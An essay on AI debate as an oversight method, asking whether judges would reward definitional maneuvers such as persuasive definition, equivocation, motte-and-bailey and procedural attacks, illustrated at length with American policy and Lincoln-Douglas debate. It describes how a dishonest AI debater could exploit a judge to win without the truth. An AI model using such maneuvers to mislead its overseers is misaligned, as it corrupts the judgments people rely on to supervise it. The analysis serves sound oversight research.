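# Can Debate-Based Oversight of AI Reward Definitional Maneuvering Over Truth?

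## How AI debate is meant to work, and what a definitional maneuver is

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check themselves. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks the winner. People can use the verdict to help decide which answer to believe. They can also use it as a reward during training, so that the systems learn whatever tends to win. Proponents hope that telling the truth tends to win.

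Competitive debaters in schools and universities have long known how to win without offering evidence about the question. A speaker can pick a definition that makes their side almost impossible to beat, or argue that the opponent broke a rule and should lose for that reason alone. If judges of AI debates reward the same moves, training on their verdicts could produce systems that are very good at arguing about words but no more truthful than before.

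### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a difficulty with human feedback. People can train an AI by showing it how to do a task or, when they cannot do the task themselves, by rating its attempts. For some tasks even rating fails, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed and need criticizing in turn. In a debate, two AIs continue this exchange until they reach something a person can judge.

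In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same, so neither debater has to defend a falsehood, although experiments usually assign one debater the wrong answer. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater learns to maximize its chance of winning.

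The paper's example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing every advantage of each place. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has in effect admitted that Bob answered her. If both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about how all the other lines would have gone, much as one game between two Go professionals is evidence about which of them is better.

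All this depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie. They said that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In 2018, they could offer only a mathematical analogy and a small experiment to support it.

The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". Without debate, H can answer only the questions it can compute directly, a class called P. If one AI supplies a supporting argument x for H to check, H can also answer questions in NP, whose answers are quick to verify once someone has found them. If an opponent then picks the most damaging reply y, the first debater wins on a question q only if some x holds up against every possible y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to this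 condition. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

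"Prime" means the same thing at every level here, so neither debater can gain by proposing a looser sense of it halfway down. In ordinary language, meanings can shift, and the last small claim the judge checks may contain a word that meant something else at the top level. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. Later theory fixed a different weakness, the original framework's assumption that the honest debater could simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. This reduces the computation needed for a refutation but doesn't prevent the words in it from changing meaning.

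The experiment in *AI safety via debate* used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, but they could not lie about a pixel. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With pixels chosen by an honest and a dishonest debater, it was right 88.9% of the time when the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games. In the four-pixel version the drop was steeper, from 85.2% to 59.7%. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since an uncommitted liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. But the liar also gained from adapting the lie during the game, and a debater who can shift the meaning of a word seems to have much the same freedom.

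People judge very differently from a six-pixel classifier. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public account, conceded that humans might be poor judges. In a talk the same year, the philosopher Amanda Askell, then working on the project, suggested that debate may amplify a judge's existing qualities. Judges above some threshold of what Askell called "rationality and goodness" would get better with the debaters' help, but debaters would learn to appeal to the worst side of judges below it.

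Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, therefore called for experiments on the judges. They proposed that people play all three parts, because AI systems could not yet debate in natural language. The experimenters would know the answer to each question, and the judge would not. They wanted to know, for a given task and judge, "is the winning debate strategy honest?" Debaters picked at random may not reveal the winning strategy, since honesty may come out ahead only because none of them has practiced lying. Irving and Askell also asked whether training improves judges, as it had improved amateur forecasters of world events, and whether restricting what debaters may say would make debates easier to judge.

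### Four maneuvers

A debater makes a definitional maneuver when they gain an advantage by setting, shifting or attacking the meaning of words, without offering new evidence on the question. Such moves are hard to ban because honest debaters also have to explain what their words mean.

The most direct maneuver is to stipulate a favorable definition. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this "persuasive definition" in 1938. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his example of two people discussing a friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education and reading and concludes that he lacks culture. The other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality and concludes that he has a far deeper culture than many better-educated people. "Culture" is vague enough to allow either reading, and it implies approval. The second speaker changes what the word describes but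 keeps the approval, which now applies to the friend even though calling him cultured adds no fact to what the speaker had already said about him.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Richard Robinson thought a persuasive definition was "at best a mistake and at worst a lie" (quoted in Pruś and Aberdein 2022, *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*). The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton thought it could be perfectly reasonable. He held that a definition used in a dispute is an argument, so the definer carries the burden of proof, and the listener may ask questions, offer a rival definition or argue for keeping the usual meaning. Pruś and Aberdein turn this into rules, adding that the definer needs a sufficient reason for replacing the existing meaning and that the setting must allow persuasion by definition. *Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton 2008) reports a further condition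 from the literature, that redefinition is admissible when a word has a gray zone and someone has to decide which cases fall inside it.

Walton's position seems stronger. ICAR's entry makes the strong objection that the speaker who called the friend uncultured was also relying on a definition, an older and more prestigious one, yet Stevenson counted only the newer one as persuasion. A rule that penalizes whoever departs from common usage would therefore give an advantage to whichever side common usage happens to support. A more useful test is whether the person offering a definition would accept it in other cases, including ones where it weakens their argument. This test allows honest clarification but usually rules out a definition made to fit one friend.

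Equivocation is harder to catch because the debater never states a definition. Suppose a shop promises refunds for any coat with a fault. A customer says that a coat's color is a fault because it suits nobody, and concludes that the shop owes a refund. Each step sounds true, but "fault" means a manufacturing defect in the shop's promise and a drawback in the customer's complaint, and no single meaning makes both statements true.

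The motte-and-bailey is a closely related maneuver, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dank stone tower that is easy to defend but unpleasant to live in. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), Shackel applied the image to thinkers who advance an exciting claim, retreat to a dull one under attack, and return to the exciting one when the critic has gone. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), which helped popularize the term, gives the example "reality is socially constructed". This is controversial as a claim about the world itself, but uncontroversial if it means that people see the world through categories they get from their society, so that one person calls blue what another calls green.

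Shackel later objected to how people were using his term. He wrote on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that a motte-and-bailey is a body of claims, so it is not itself a fallacy. He added that the retreat need not involve equivocation, because a speaker can swap one claim for another in different words. A judge who looks only for words with two meanings will miss such a swap, and would do better to write down the debater's opening claim and compare it with the claim they defend at the end. Honest debaters also narrow their claims, but they say so and give up the stronger claim for good.

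The judge in an AI debate may not know what the key terms mean. Irving and colleagues imagined a judge with no knowledge of category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, who reads that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can still conclude that the free functor is unique. This inference holds whatever a functor is, but only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout, and a judge who doesn't know the terms would have trouble noticing if a meaning changed. Irving and colleagues asked whether a debater could sneak in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. Such a case soon came up in OpenAI's own debates about physics, in an argument about an iceberg.

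A debater can also attack the wording of the question. Suppose someone asks a dog's owner whether the dog bit the mail carrier, whose hand is bandaged. The owner replies that "bit" is a loaded word, and that nobody can say until we settle how deep a tooth has to go. But the answer is the same under every reasonable definition of "bit".

Sometimes, though, the wording is the problem. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. (Roughly, the question is whether letting a computer flip coins allows it to solve more problems quickly.) The lay judge had misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never found out what the judge was thinking, so failed to correct an easy mistake. In a second debate, the organizers let a judge ask questions throughout.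 An honest debater needs to be able to say "that is not what the question means", and a ban on discussing the wording would not have improved the first debate. This kind of clarification differs from the dog owner's reply because the two readings led to different answers, and the debater who clarifies can say what the answer is on each.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) recommends that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. The recommendation is sensible because some questions have no answer that a short debate can reach, but it also gives a debater who is losing on the facts a respectable reason to call the question too vague. The paper concedes that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. It also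 concedes that researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might miss a case where a debater should have pleaded ignorance and did not.

The last maneuver moves the dispute to the rules. Suppose a couple are arguing about whether they can afford a car. One produces a bank statement, and the other replies that it doesn't count because they had agreed not to discuss money at dinner. Strictly, this procedural objection is about conduct rather than the meaning of words, though it often turns into a quarrel over what the rule means. The objection is legitimate when the breach bears on the evidence. If one of them had misread the balance aloud, the other would be right to say so and to trust the remaining figures less. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish misleading behavior once the other debater has exposed it, even if that leaves the original question unanswered.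 This is a reasonable deterrent against lying, but it also lets a debater win without answering the question, and a judge who defines "misleading" broadly will hear many such accusations.

### Who gains from the move

How much harm a maneuver does depends on whether it helps either side equally or helps the wrong side more. Scott Alexander drew a related distinction in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay on political persuasion. He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right, and called violence and rhetoric symmetric because they work equally well for both sides. In AI debate, some moves could be worse than symmetric, working better for the side that is wrong.

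In an invented example, a judge picks the right answer in 70 of 100 debates, and a certain maneuver is worth 9 points to whichever debater uses it.

| Who uses the maneuver (invented numbers) | Honest debater wins | Dishonest debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 30 |
| Dishonest debater only | 61 | 39 |
| Honest debater only | 79 | 21 |
| Both | 70 | 30 |

The judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 61% if only the wrong side uses the maneuver and returns to 70% if both do. Using the maneuver raises the honest debater's win rate from 61% to 70% if the opponent also uses it, and from 70% to 79% if the opponent doesn't. The dishonest debater also gains 9 percentage points in either case. Training therefore rewards each debater for using the maneuver whatever the other does, so both should end up using it, leaving the judge as accurate as if neither had. Alexander likewise advises using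 symmetric weapons because the other side will. In self-play, where a single model argues both sides, the model is rewarded for the maneuver in both roles.

When both debaters use the maneuver, an accuracy score would not reveal a problem. The honest debater still wins 40 more debates in 100 than the dishonest one, so the pressure toward correct answers is as strong as before. (If only the dishonest debater uses the maneuver, that margin shrinks to 22.) But the model has learned to quibble, and quibbles now take up part of an already short debate.

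The table assumes that the maneuver is worth the same to both sides, which may well be false. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind has reason to start a large, risky fight, because losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. They expected the same in debate, and noted that misleading statements are one way to raise the stakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack on the wording confuses the judge so much that one verdict in four is a coin flip. The judge's accuracy then falls from 70% to 65% (three quarters of 70% plus one quarter of 50%). The honest debater's chance of winning drops by 5 points no matter who started the confusion, so only the dishonest debater has a reason to start it.

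If only the dishonest debater can use a maneuver, accuracy will drop in both cases, so an experiment with that design cannot distinguish them. Letting the honest debater use it too would restore the 9 points lost in the first case but none of the 5 lost in the second.

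## Topicality: winning on the meaning of the resolution in American policy debate

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue about a resolution, which usually says that the federal government should do something. College teams across the country debate the same resolution for an academic year. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan as an example of the resolution and argues for it. The negative team can attack the plan on its merits or offer a better one, called a counterplan. It can also argue topicality, the claim that the plan isn't an example of the resolution. A judge who accepts a topicality argument normally votes against the affirmative without deciding whether the plan would work.

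### A topicality argument in the 2005 national final

The 2005 resolution at the National Debate Tournament, one of the main championships in college policy debate, was that the federal government should establish "an energy policy requiring a substantial reduction" in the country's non-governmental consumption of fossil fuels. In the final, Northwestern University, on the affirmative side, proposed cutting fossil fuel use and replacing it with solar energy. The University of California, Berkeley, on the negative side, argued that the resolution allowed the cut but not the solar energy. Debaters call this kind of topicality argument extra-topicality, because only part of the plan goes beyond the resolution.

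A topicality argument has four parts. The first is the interpretation, a definition of one or more words in the resolution. Berkeley defined an energy policy as regulation, and "requiring" as commanding. Under these definitions, an affirmative team could propose a cap on fossil fuels, a carbon tax or a system of tradable permits, but not promote another source of energy. The second part is the violation, the reason the plan doesn't fit the interpretation. Northwestern's plan regulated fossil fuels but also specified what would replace them.

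The negative then offers standards, which are reasons to prefer its interpretation. Two common standards are limits and ground. Limits are about how many different plans an interpretation allows, and so how much the negative has to prepare for. Ground is about how many good arguments the interpretation leaves each side. Berkeley relied mostly on ground. If a plan only cuts fossil fuels, the teams can argue about what would replace them, and the negative may be able to show that the replacement would be harmful or would never arrive. Northwestern had prevented that argument by writing solar energy into the plan. Finally, the negative has to show that the violation is a voting issue, meaning that it is enough reason for the affirmative to lose. Berkeley argued that it was, because the addition took away arguments Berkeley had a right to make.

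Northwestern replied with its own definitions. It quoted Waxman, a member of Congress, to support a broad sense of "energy policy" that includes generating, using and conserving energy. It also argued that to reduce something is to replace it, citing a Canadian newswire item about the electronics company Hitachi, which wanted to reduce its costs by replacing internal systems. Under that definition, the solar energy was part of what the resolution called for.

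Northwestern won by three votes to two. Four of the five judges published their reasons in *Judges Ballots 2005*, and all four thought the Hitachi definition was weak evidence. Lee (2005) called it "bad", McCartney called it "mediocre at best", Olney called it "pretty crappy", and Brar wrote that it "wasn't great".

McCartney and Brar still accepted the definition. Northwestern had argued that any definition is better than none, and Berkeley had defined "energy policy" and "requiring" but not "reduce". Brar thought Berkeley had probably done better at showing that Northwestern's interpretation was bad, but voted for Northwestern, partly because Berkeley had no rival definition of such an important word. Brar also saw some sense in the newswire item, since a company that needs the same output has to replace what it removes. That may well be true of energy too, but it doesn't establish what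 "reduce" means. Someone who eats less bread has reduced their bread consumption whether or not they eat more rice.

Olney thought that Berkeley didn't need a separate definition, because if an energy policy is a regulation, any reduction it requires has to come from regulating. Lee found that the item had nothing to do with energy policy and didn't accept it, even though it was the only evidence on the word. Both voted for Berkeley on topicality. Lee would apparently have voted for Northwestern without the topicality argument, because Lee thought that Northwestern had strong answers to Berkeley's other main argument, a counterplan in which the fifty states would act instead of the federal government.

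McCartney and Brar also had a reason that didn't depend on any definition. Northwestern had asked the judges to value imagining a solar society above other consequences, and Berkeley dropped its case for a different standard in its last speech. Both judges therefore concluded that the policy arguments Berkeley wanted to protect mattered less. An early choice of standard thus made a dubious definition less damaging.

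### Competing interpretations and reasonability

Judges use two main standards to decide whether a plan is topical. Under competing interpretations, the judge compares the two teams' readings of the resolution, adopts the better one, and votes against a plan that doesn't fit it. Under reasonability, the plan only has to fit a reading that is good enough, even if the negative has a slightly better one. Coaches disagree about which to use. DebateUS's *Debating Topicality*, a guide for students, gives the usual argument for reasonability, that words have many meanings and the negative can always find one that excludes the plan. DebateDrills' *An Argument for Reasonability Pt. 1* (2021), written for Lincoln-Douglas, a one-on-one format, similarly objects that under competing interpretations the smallest advantage is enough to win.

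In the 2005 final, neither team contested the standard of competing interpretations, so Olney asked which reading would make for better debates if every team adopted it. He thought Berkeley's clearly would, because under Northwestern's, negative teams would have to research every energy source that an affirmative might attach to a cut in fossil fuels. But Olney added that a rigorous defense of reasonability "would certainly have been enough to sway my decision". Northwestern never made that defense, which would have left the plan, the definitions and the evidence unchanged.

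If both dissenting judges had applied reasonability, Northwestern would probably have won more easily. Its plan required a large cut in fossil fuels, and many people would call a switch to solar energy an energy policy. Lee's vote would have been more likely to change than Olney's, since Olney leaned slightly toward Berkeley on the counterplan and might have voted for Berkeley anyway.

Reading out a dictionary definition of "reduce" could also have helped Berkeley, because Northwestern could then no longer have argued that its own definition was the only one. McCartney doubted that Berkeley had lost enough ground to justify a vote on topicality, and might not have voted differently. But Brar thought Berkeley was probably ahead on ground, and changing Brar's vote alone would have given Berkeley the title.

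Each standard has a drawback. Competing interpretations rewards a negative team for finding a definition slightly narrower than the plan, however ordinary the plan is. Reasonability removes most of that reward, but the judge has to decide how good a definition must be, and debaters may not be able to predict the answer. Reasonability seems better for someone who wants to know whether the plan is a good idea. Under it, a judge comes close to asking whether the dispute over a word would matter to a sensible person who had used it, and could reject the Hitachi definition without waiting for Berkeley to produce another.

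### Correct meaning or fair debate

Both yardsticks require some idea of what makes one reading of a resolution better than another. Debaters distinguish semantic arguments, about what the words of the resolution mean, from pragmatic arguments, about the benefits of reading them a certain way. Berkeley's appeal to lost ground was pragmatic. A definition can have strong semantic support but weak pragmatic support, or the reverse.

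Jake Nebel, a philosopher and debate coach, argued in 2015 for what he called the priority of resolutional semantics. A simple case for this view is that tournament organizers have told everyone to debate a particular sentence, and the advantages of debating a different one are no evidence about what this one means. If the resolution is poor, the organizers should write a better one next year.

Nebel is best known for an argument about plural nouns that come without "some" or "all". Suppose the resolution is "Cities ought to ban private cars", and the affirmative defends a ban in Venice. Venice would be enough if "cities" meant "some cities", but sentences of this kind usually state a generalization. One example doesn't establish a generalization, just as one three-legged dog doesn't show that dogs have three legs. Debaters call the argument "Nebel T", and it became common in Lincoln-Douglas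 debate. Nebel also taught the linguistics behind it in Victory Briefs' *Lincoln-Douglas Lesson*, a course that starts with how ordinary language expresses generalizations and then applies this to debate resolutions.

This matters because a ban in Venice is a different question from a ban in cities generally. Todd Graham, a college debate coach, also argued for accuracy in a co-written article, *Back to its Roots: Accuracy as the Litmus Test for Topicality*.

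The pragmatic reply is that a resolution exists to produce good debates. If the correct reading leaves one team with nothing sensible to say, students will spend a year learning very little, and a slightly strained reading would serve them better. Ethos Debate, a coaching website, discusses a common version of this argument, in which a debater says it is unreasonable to make them defend a position that nobody would really defend. In the writer's experience, this argument "works a significant majority of the time". The writer finds it most convincing when two readings are equally accurate and fairness breaks the tie. This limit seems sensible because fairness then only decides between meanings the resolution could already have.

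A skilled team can exploit either a semantic or a pragmatic test. In 2005, Northwestern took the semantic position that the words of the resolution mattered more than arbitrary claims about ground, and Olney thought Northwestern was ahead on that point. But Northwestern used this position to defend a definition taken from a story about Hitachi's costs. A semantic test helps only if the judge also asks whether the evidence shows how people use the word in that context. Under a pragmatic test, any team can complain that its job is too hard under the other side's definition.

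The pragmatic test is also much less useful when the purpose of a debate is to find an answer. In a competition, each team should have a fair chance because they are there to test their skill. But someone who asks two AI systems whether a drug is safe with alcohol doesn't need both to have plenty to say. If the combination is dangerous, the system arguing that it is safe should run out of good arguments. A definition of "safe" that gave both systems an equal chance would answer a question the person hadn't asked.

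### What judges do with definitions

Whether an argument about words succeeds depends a good deal on the judge's philosophy, or "paradigm". Goodnight and Mitchell (2008) describe in *Forensics as Scholarship* how tournament debate began with a single model, stock issues, and later acquired many others.

A stock-issues judge has a fixed list of things the affirmative must prove. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017) lists harms (there is a problem), inherency (present policy won't fix it), solvency (the plan will) and topicality (the plan falls within the resolution). The affirmative normally has to win on every item, so a plan outside the resolution loses however much good it would do. The negative can therefore win by persuading the judge to accept a definition that excludes the plan, just as it can by showing that the plan would fail.

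A policymaker judge behaves more like a legislator and compares the plan with present policy or a counterplan. This leaves less room for arguments about definitions, since no legislator would reject a good energy bill because it fell outside a debate topic. The negative has to explain why the judge should set the comparison aside, usually by arguing that it is unfair if the affirmative can propose anything.

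A tabula rasa ("blank slate") judge tries to bring no prior views to the debate. Corbit describes this as accepting whatever rules a debater argues for effectively. This approach protects students from a judge's prejudices, but it also lets a bad definition stand unless the other team defeats it. McCartney and Brar came close to it when they accepted a definition they thought was weak, since Berkeley had offered no alternative.

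In practice, a judge can't leave everything to the debaters. In 2005 Lee accepted that Waxman's experience in Congress made him a good authority on "energy policy", because Berkeley hadn't denied it. Lee also accepted Berkeley's point that Waxman had not been speaking about policies that reduce consumption, because Northwestern hadn't denied that. Neither team had explained which point mattered more, so Lee had to decide. Asafu-Adjaye (2021), in *The Tabula Rasa Myth*, complains that debaters in Lincoln-Douglas topicality debates constantly stress the arguments they are winning without comparing them with the ones they are losing, and that judges then write decisions as though the debaters had made the comparison.

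Many judges publish their preferences so that debaters can adapt to them. In the *Judge Philosophy Booklet* (2021) from the UIL, the league that runs school debate in Texas, one judge claims to be tabula rasa but compares policies when the debaters don't discuss how to judge the round, and sets a high standard for topicality. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of these statements from American parliamentary debate, one judge prefers to see that the plan actually harmed the other team in that round, but doesn't insist on it. Another judge in that collection puts arguments about the rules before everything else and uses competing interpretations by default. The same topicality argument could easily win before this judge and lose before the previous one.

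Corbit thinks that judges' philosophies, feedback and written reasons have steered college debaters toward gamesmanship. As very fast, jargon-filled speaking spread, judges at first criticized it on their ballots, but later accepted it and coached their own students to do it. Several groups set up new debate associations to escape these habits, but each association soon developed them too. The dissertation relies on earlier scholarship and a close reading of one 2014 final, so it doesn't separate the effect of judging from that of competition itself. Still, the history suggests that starting a new debate format with similar incentives may not fix the old one's problems.

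### How often topicality decides a round

Nobody appears to have published a count of rounds won on topicality. In 2002, a college debate director who wrote a column for high school coaches estimated that negative teams on the national circuit raised topicality in as many as 95% of their opening speeches but argued it in perhaps 5% of their closing ones. If this one person's impressions are roughly right, topicality decides few rounds but takes up some time in nearly all of them.

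The gap makes sense given the incentives. A negative team can state a topicality argument in fifteen seconds, and the affirmative usually needs longer to answer it. The affirmative can lose on topicality but almost never wins on it, so the negative risks only the time it spends. DebateUS advises students to raise topicality early, partly so they can fall back on it if they seem unlikely to win on the substance. A team with a strong case against the plan needs this fallback less, so a judge who readily votes on topicality will often help the side with the weaker case.

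The UIL's *2025 CX State Judges* (2025) asked judges at the Texas state tournament to rate topicality from 1 ("rarely vote on") to 5 ("vote on often"). The ratings help debaters prepare, but they may not show how often topicality decides rounds, because a judge who is willing to vote on it may seldom hear a good topicality argument. DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on* reviews ballots from one tournament in public forum, another American format, and mentions a couple of judges who paid close attention to definitions. The organizers had told these judges to base their decisions on the arguments, which may have affected what they wrote.

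There is better information on how often judges disagree. According to the results sheet of the National Debate Tournament (2005), panels of five or seven judges decided the seven debates from the quarterfinals on, and only one decision was unanimous. Eight of the 37 votes went to the losing team. Of the 81 pairs of judges who sat on a panel together, 51 (63%) voted the same way.

Judges who flipped coins would agree about half the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. For these panels, κ = (0.63 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low for such experienced judges, but late rounds match the best teams against each other and should be unusually hard to call. Topicality isn't the only cause of disagreement.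 The 2012 final also split three to two, and in *Judges Ballots 2012*, Galloway (2012) explained a vote that rested on whether the world is better described as complex or linear.

In *An examination of debater and judge perceptions in debate*, Weaver (2011) applied kappa to a much larger group, 380 debaters and 95 judges at seven college tournaments. The study examined whether debaters and judges agreed about who had won, how well people had spoken and which criteria mattered. This is relevant to whether debaters understand their judges, but not to whether two judges would treat the same definition alike.

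A design from outside the United States would come closer. In *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges*, a study of British Parliamentary debate, experienced and lay panels decided the same debates separately. Researchers could add a topicality argument to some debates, leave it out of otherwise identical ones, and see how many votes it changed. They still couldn't tell whether the changed votes were more accurate, because there is no known correct answer to whether the government should require a switch to solar energy, whereas the questions in AI debate experiments usually have one.

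### Why debaters keep topicality

If judges refused to hear topicality arguments, an affirmative team could propose whatever it liked. DebateUS gives the example of a plan that increases education spending by $1, under a resolution that calls for a substantial increase. The affirmative can claim that this is substantial by defining the word as a tiny fraction of a percent. The negative may have excellent evidence that large increases in school budgets are wasted, but none of it applies to a single dollar. Its only good argument is that $1 isn't what anyone means by "substantial".

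A ban on topicality arguments would therefore reward definitional maneuvers by the affirmative instead of the negative. The maneuvers would probably get worse, because the affirmative chooses its plan before the round and could design one that was almost impossible to oppose. Judges would do better to keep topicality and be stricter about the definitions they accept. A judge who applied reasonability could reject both the $1 plan and a far-fetched objection to a normal plan.

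Organizers can also settle some of the topic's boundaries in advance. *2025-2026 Novice Policy*, a set of rules for beginners, limits which plans affirmative teams may use in the first semester and lifts most of the limits in the second. Beginners may still argue topicality, but there is less to dispute. This works because organizers know the resolution months ahead. Limits like these can't be set in advance for an AI debate on a question that someone has just typed, but that person may be available to explain what they meant, unlike the committee that worded a debate resolution.

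## Arguments about rules and frameworks in Lincoln-Douglas debate

Lincoln-Douglas is a high school format in which two students debate a question of values, such as whether a just society should use the death penalty. It is named after the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. The affirmative opens with a six-minute speech and the negative answers for seven. The affirmative then has four minutes, the negative six, and the affirmative a final three. Students argue about topicality here too, and also about what should count as a reason to vote for either side.

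### The value and the criterion

Each debater usually names a value, such as justice, and a value criterion, the standard for measuring it. According to the *Guide to Judging Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, the affirmative presents both before its main arguments.

Suppose the resolution is that a just society ought not to use the death penalty, and both debaters choose justice as their value. The affirmative's criterion is respect for human worth. The negative's is deterring crime, and the negative has several good studies showing that executions prevent murders. If the affirmative persuades the judge that respect for human worth comes first, the negative loses without the judge having to decide whether the studies are right.

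In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, Nelson (2008), a coach with a law degree, complains that students spend much of their time arguing over which standard comes first, hoping to exclude everything their opponent has said. He points out that people don't settle moral questions this way. Someone who thinks execution is a proportional punishment for murder still cares how many innocent people die, and will argue that the number is small enough to accept.

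The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the affirmative is ahead by 2 points on human worth and the negative is ahead by 6 on deterrence. If the judge adopts a single criterion, the affirmative only has to show that human worth is slightly more important, and the judge then ignores the 6 points on deterrence. If the judge instead gives human worth a weight of w and deterrence a weight of 1 − w, the affirmative wins only when 2w > 6(1 − w), which means w > 0.75.

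Nelson would drop the criterion and let debaters compare their arguments directly. Barnes (2006), a philosopher who had written a Lincoln-Douglas textbook, asked the league's rules committee to stop recommending values and criteria. He traced the problem partly to a misunderstanding of the term "value premise". It originally meant a premise about values, stated as a complete sentence, but debaters came to use it for a single word such as "justice".

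Barnes still thinks that every argument about values needs a general moral principle, because facts alone can't show that something is right or wrong. For example, deterrence studies don't show that executions are just unless preventing murders is relevant to justice. Some framing is therefore unavoidable, but it is better to state a principle in a complete sentence than to name a value such as "justice". An opponent can look for counterexamples to a sentence like "it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally", which isn't possible with a single word.

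### Kritiks

A kritik challenges an assumption the other side makes or the language it uses. For example, a debater might argue that the judge should reject the opponent's case because it takes capitalism for granted. Like a criterion, a kritik can make the opponent's evidence irrelevant without disputing it.

Barnes would allow a kritik only if it affects whether the resolution is true. His example is the resolution that it is unjust for the state to promote private enterprise with eminent domain, its power to take private property. If a debater shows that justice and injustice don't exist, then nothing is unjust and the resolution is false, so the judge should consider the argument. But if a debater argues that a vote for the negative would legitimize an oppressive regime, the judge should ignore the argument, even if it is true. Barnes compares the judge to a Super Bowl referee who learns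 that one team has promised its profits to starving children.

Nelson uses a different test, borrowed from policy debate. The debater has to show that the assumption causes some harm and offer an alternative that avoids it. A problem that would exist whichever side won is no reason to prefer either side.

Both tests leave room for serious kritiks. In *Nobody Knows the Trouble I See*, Alston and Timmons defend arguments about race and privilege. The two coaches think many students, judges and other coaches dismiss these arguments because they have never had to think about the subject. If the studies in the death penalty debate assume that courts convict the right people, but courts wrongly convict Black defendants more often, that error bears directly on whether the punishment is just. A judge who refused all kritiks might never hear this argument, particularly if both debaters shared the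 studies' assumption.

### Theory arguments

In a theory argument, a debater claims that the opponent broke a rule of fair debate and should lose the round for it. The argument has the same four parts as a topicality argument, with the rule in place of a definition. But it doesn't have to be about the resolution, and the debater can make up the rule on the day of the debate.

There are good reasons to let debaters argue about the rules. In *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, Jacobs lists "self-administration" among the obligations of reasonable argument, meaning that the people arguing have to manage the discussion themselves. Some complaints about an opponent's tactics are also fair. A negative debater may offer a counterplan that copies most of the affirmative's plan and changes one detail, so that the affirmative's six-minute speech now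 supports both sides. The debater may offer three such counterplans and reserve the right to abandon any of them. If the affirmative can't object, it may have to answer all three in four minutes, after which the negative can drop two.

Critics call other theory arguments frivolous because the rules they propose protect little of value. DebateDrills, a coaching company, gives an example about disclosure, which means showing an opponent one's case before the round. Most debaters accept a rule that the affirmative must disclose 30 minutes ahead, but a negative debater then proposes 31. Slightly more notice is slightly better, so under competing interpretations the affirmative may lose for having given only 30, and once everyone gives 31, a debater can make the same argument for 32.

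The same writer describes a rule about where in a speech the affirmative must put its theory arguments. Complaining that the affirmative broke this rule takes one of the negative's seven minutes, far more than the few seconds of searching the rule would save.

The sequel, DebateDrills' *An Argument for Reasonability Pt. 2* (2021), answers the objection that reasonability leaves too much to the judge. It proposes that judges vote on theory only when an argument prevents them from evaluating the round impartially, not merely because one debater has an advantage. Without this limit, a debater whose expert has no qualifications could propose a rule against citing experts with PhDs, and the opponent would then lose for having better evidence. If the aim were to find the right answer, this would probably be the worst result theory could produce, and the proposed limit would prevent it. The limit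 helps less with the 31-minute rule, since late disclosure may also make a round harder to judge well. For that case, the article relies on weighing the small unfairness against the lost time.

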